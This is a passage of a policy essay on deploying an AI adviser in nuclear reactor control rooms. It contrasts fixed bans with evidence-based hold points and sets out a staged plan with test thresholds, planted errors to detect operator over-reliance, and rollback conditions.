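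### A fixed delay or hold points

One way to go slowly is to ban a use of AI for a set time, say five years. The rule is simple, everyone can see whether a company is obeying it, and a company with money at stake can't argue its way round it. But the ban ends on the set date whatever the evidence shows, and if nobody runs tests in the meantime, the industry will know no more at the end than at the start. A ban on "AI in control rooms" would also block a search tool for as long as a reactor controller.

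Hold points instead make each step depend on evidence. A good system can pass quickly, but no system moves to the next step until there is evidence to support it. EASA's policy on solo flying in cruise is close to this. The weakness is that somebody has to judge the evidence, often after the owner has spent a lot of money and wants approval. The owner and the regulator should therefore write down the pass mark before the test. The IAEA likewise recommends specifying in advance how to measure performance at each level of human oversight.

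Hold points also need minimum times, because some kinds of evidence can't be gathered any faster. A winter trial like the one at Yokkaichi cannot show how a controller will perform in August, and operators' skills may take years to fade. Requiring both evidence and a minimum time is better than requiring either alone, because the decision to advance a system then rests on evidence that has had time to appear.

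The most important hold point may come when the AI's role changes but its software does not. In the sandbox's inspection example, the AI might first recommend extra places to inspect while people carried on with their normal programme, which would still find a defect the AI missed. Later, the AI might decide which places nobody needed to inspect, and then no one would check those places for defects it had missed.

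### A staged plan for a control-room adviser

Suppose a plant owner wants an AI adviser that reads the reactor's instruments and recommends one of the plant's approved procedures. The illustrative plan below follows advice from the sandbox to start with an advisory role, from the IAEA to run AI in parallel with existing methods and raise its autonomy gradually, and from Adelard to go no further than limited control for now. The numbers don't come from these sources but from the usual testing formula, at 95 per cent confidence, and from guesses about how long some problems take to appear.

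Before it begins, the owner shows that the adviser is likely to be better than a conventional alternative, locks the version, and tests the crews on the simulator without the adviser.

| Stage | What the adviser does | Evidence needed to move on | Minimum time | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reads live data through a one-way link; only the project's engineers see its output | No wrong recommendation in 299 independent simulated faults; an explanation for every disagreement with the crew | 2 years | A wrong recommendation or any retraining restarts the count |
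| Advice outside the control room | Advises engineers who review events and plan work, after they have written down their own view | Engineers reject 29 out of 29 planted errors; crews on the simulator reject 29 out of 29 wrong recommendations | 1 year | Engineers act on a wrong answer in real work, or the plant moves outside the tested conditions |
| Advice in the control room | Recommends procedures on a separate screen, in slow events only | Crews score as well without the adviser as they did before it arrived | 3 years | Scores fall by more than an agreed margin, or a crew follows wrong advice in the plant |
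| Limited action | Makes small adjustments within fixed limits, which the crew can stop at any time | For wider limits: 30 plant-years without a shutdown caused by the AI | No fixed end | The AI causes a shutdown, or crews can no longer do the task by hand |

Shadow running costs little, and it is safe because nothing the AI recommends can affect the plant. Two years would normally include every season and at least one refuelling shutdown. The IAEA notes that disagreements between the AI and the crew can also expose faults in existing practice, so the engineers should not assume that the crew was right. The simulated faults are necessary because the real plant will have very few. At ten minutes each, experts could judge 299 recommendations in about 50 hours. If they found no errors, the result would support a claim of less than one error in 100.

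The next stage tests how people use the adviser while they still have time to think. IAEA wants owners to find out before deployment how people use an AI system, which may not be what the designers intended. Some engineers may ignore it, and others may stop writing down their own view until they have seen the answer. Planted errors would reveal the second habit. An owner should also look at how often people disagree with the AI because, as IAEA observes, a person who accepts every recommendation is not serving as a backstop. But people may also agree often because the adviser is good, and an owner can distinguish the two cases only by planting errors.

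Meanwhile, crews practise with the adviser on the simulator, where about one run in ten contains bad advice. To pass, a crew must catch all 29 pieces of bad advice. A crew that catches 95 per cent of bad advice has a 23 per cent chance of passing, and one that catches 99 per cent has about a 75 per cent chance. Hold points will therefore stop some systems that are good enough. To reduce this, the owner could decide beforehand to use 46 pieces of bad advice and allow one miss, which supports the same claim.

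In the control room, the adviser should go blank during the first part of an emergency, when nobody has time to check it. The crew keeps its original displays and procedures, and should be free to ignore the adviser without giving a reason. The sandbox participants wanted users to start in "a spirit of distrust", but foresaw that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. If that happens, agreeing with the AI becomes easier than overruling it, and the crew becomes a much weaker check.

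This stage lasts three years mainly to show whether operators' skills decline. An owner could add the same few faults to each yearly operating test, have operators handle them without the adviser, and get three sets of results to compare with the first. If the scores drop, taking the adviser away for some shifts may be enough to restore them.

Letting the AI take limited action comes last and needs its own safety case, because the evidence so far is about advice. The sandbox report recommends assuming that training data are inadequate whenever an AI model moves to a new phase of operation, unless the owner can show otherwise. It also recommends that the system automatically enter a safe state when a fault occurs, leaving the operator enough time to decide what to do. Here that could mean handing the valve back to the conventional controller and holding the plant steady. Similar plants could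 pool their experience to reach the 30 plant-years needed for wider limits.

The plan puts the adviser in the control room after three years at the earliest and lets it act after six. This is at the optimistic end of Adelard's range of three to ten years for AI in control rooms. The same schedule would be far too slow for a document assistant. A chemical works with a slow process and a reliable shutdown system could shorten most of the stages, as Yokkaichi did. A new version should start again in shadow while the old one stays in service, and run at one or two plants before the rest of the fleet adopts it.

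All of this depends on being able to return to the previous stage, and an owner who has cut the crew, removed the old displays or let manual skills lapse cannot do that. The owner should therefore make none of those savings until the stage that depends on them has run its full time, and should keep the means of reversing them for as long as the AI is in use. This removes much of the early financial benefit, and companies will probably resist it more than any of the tests.
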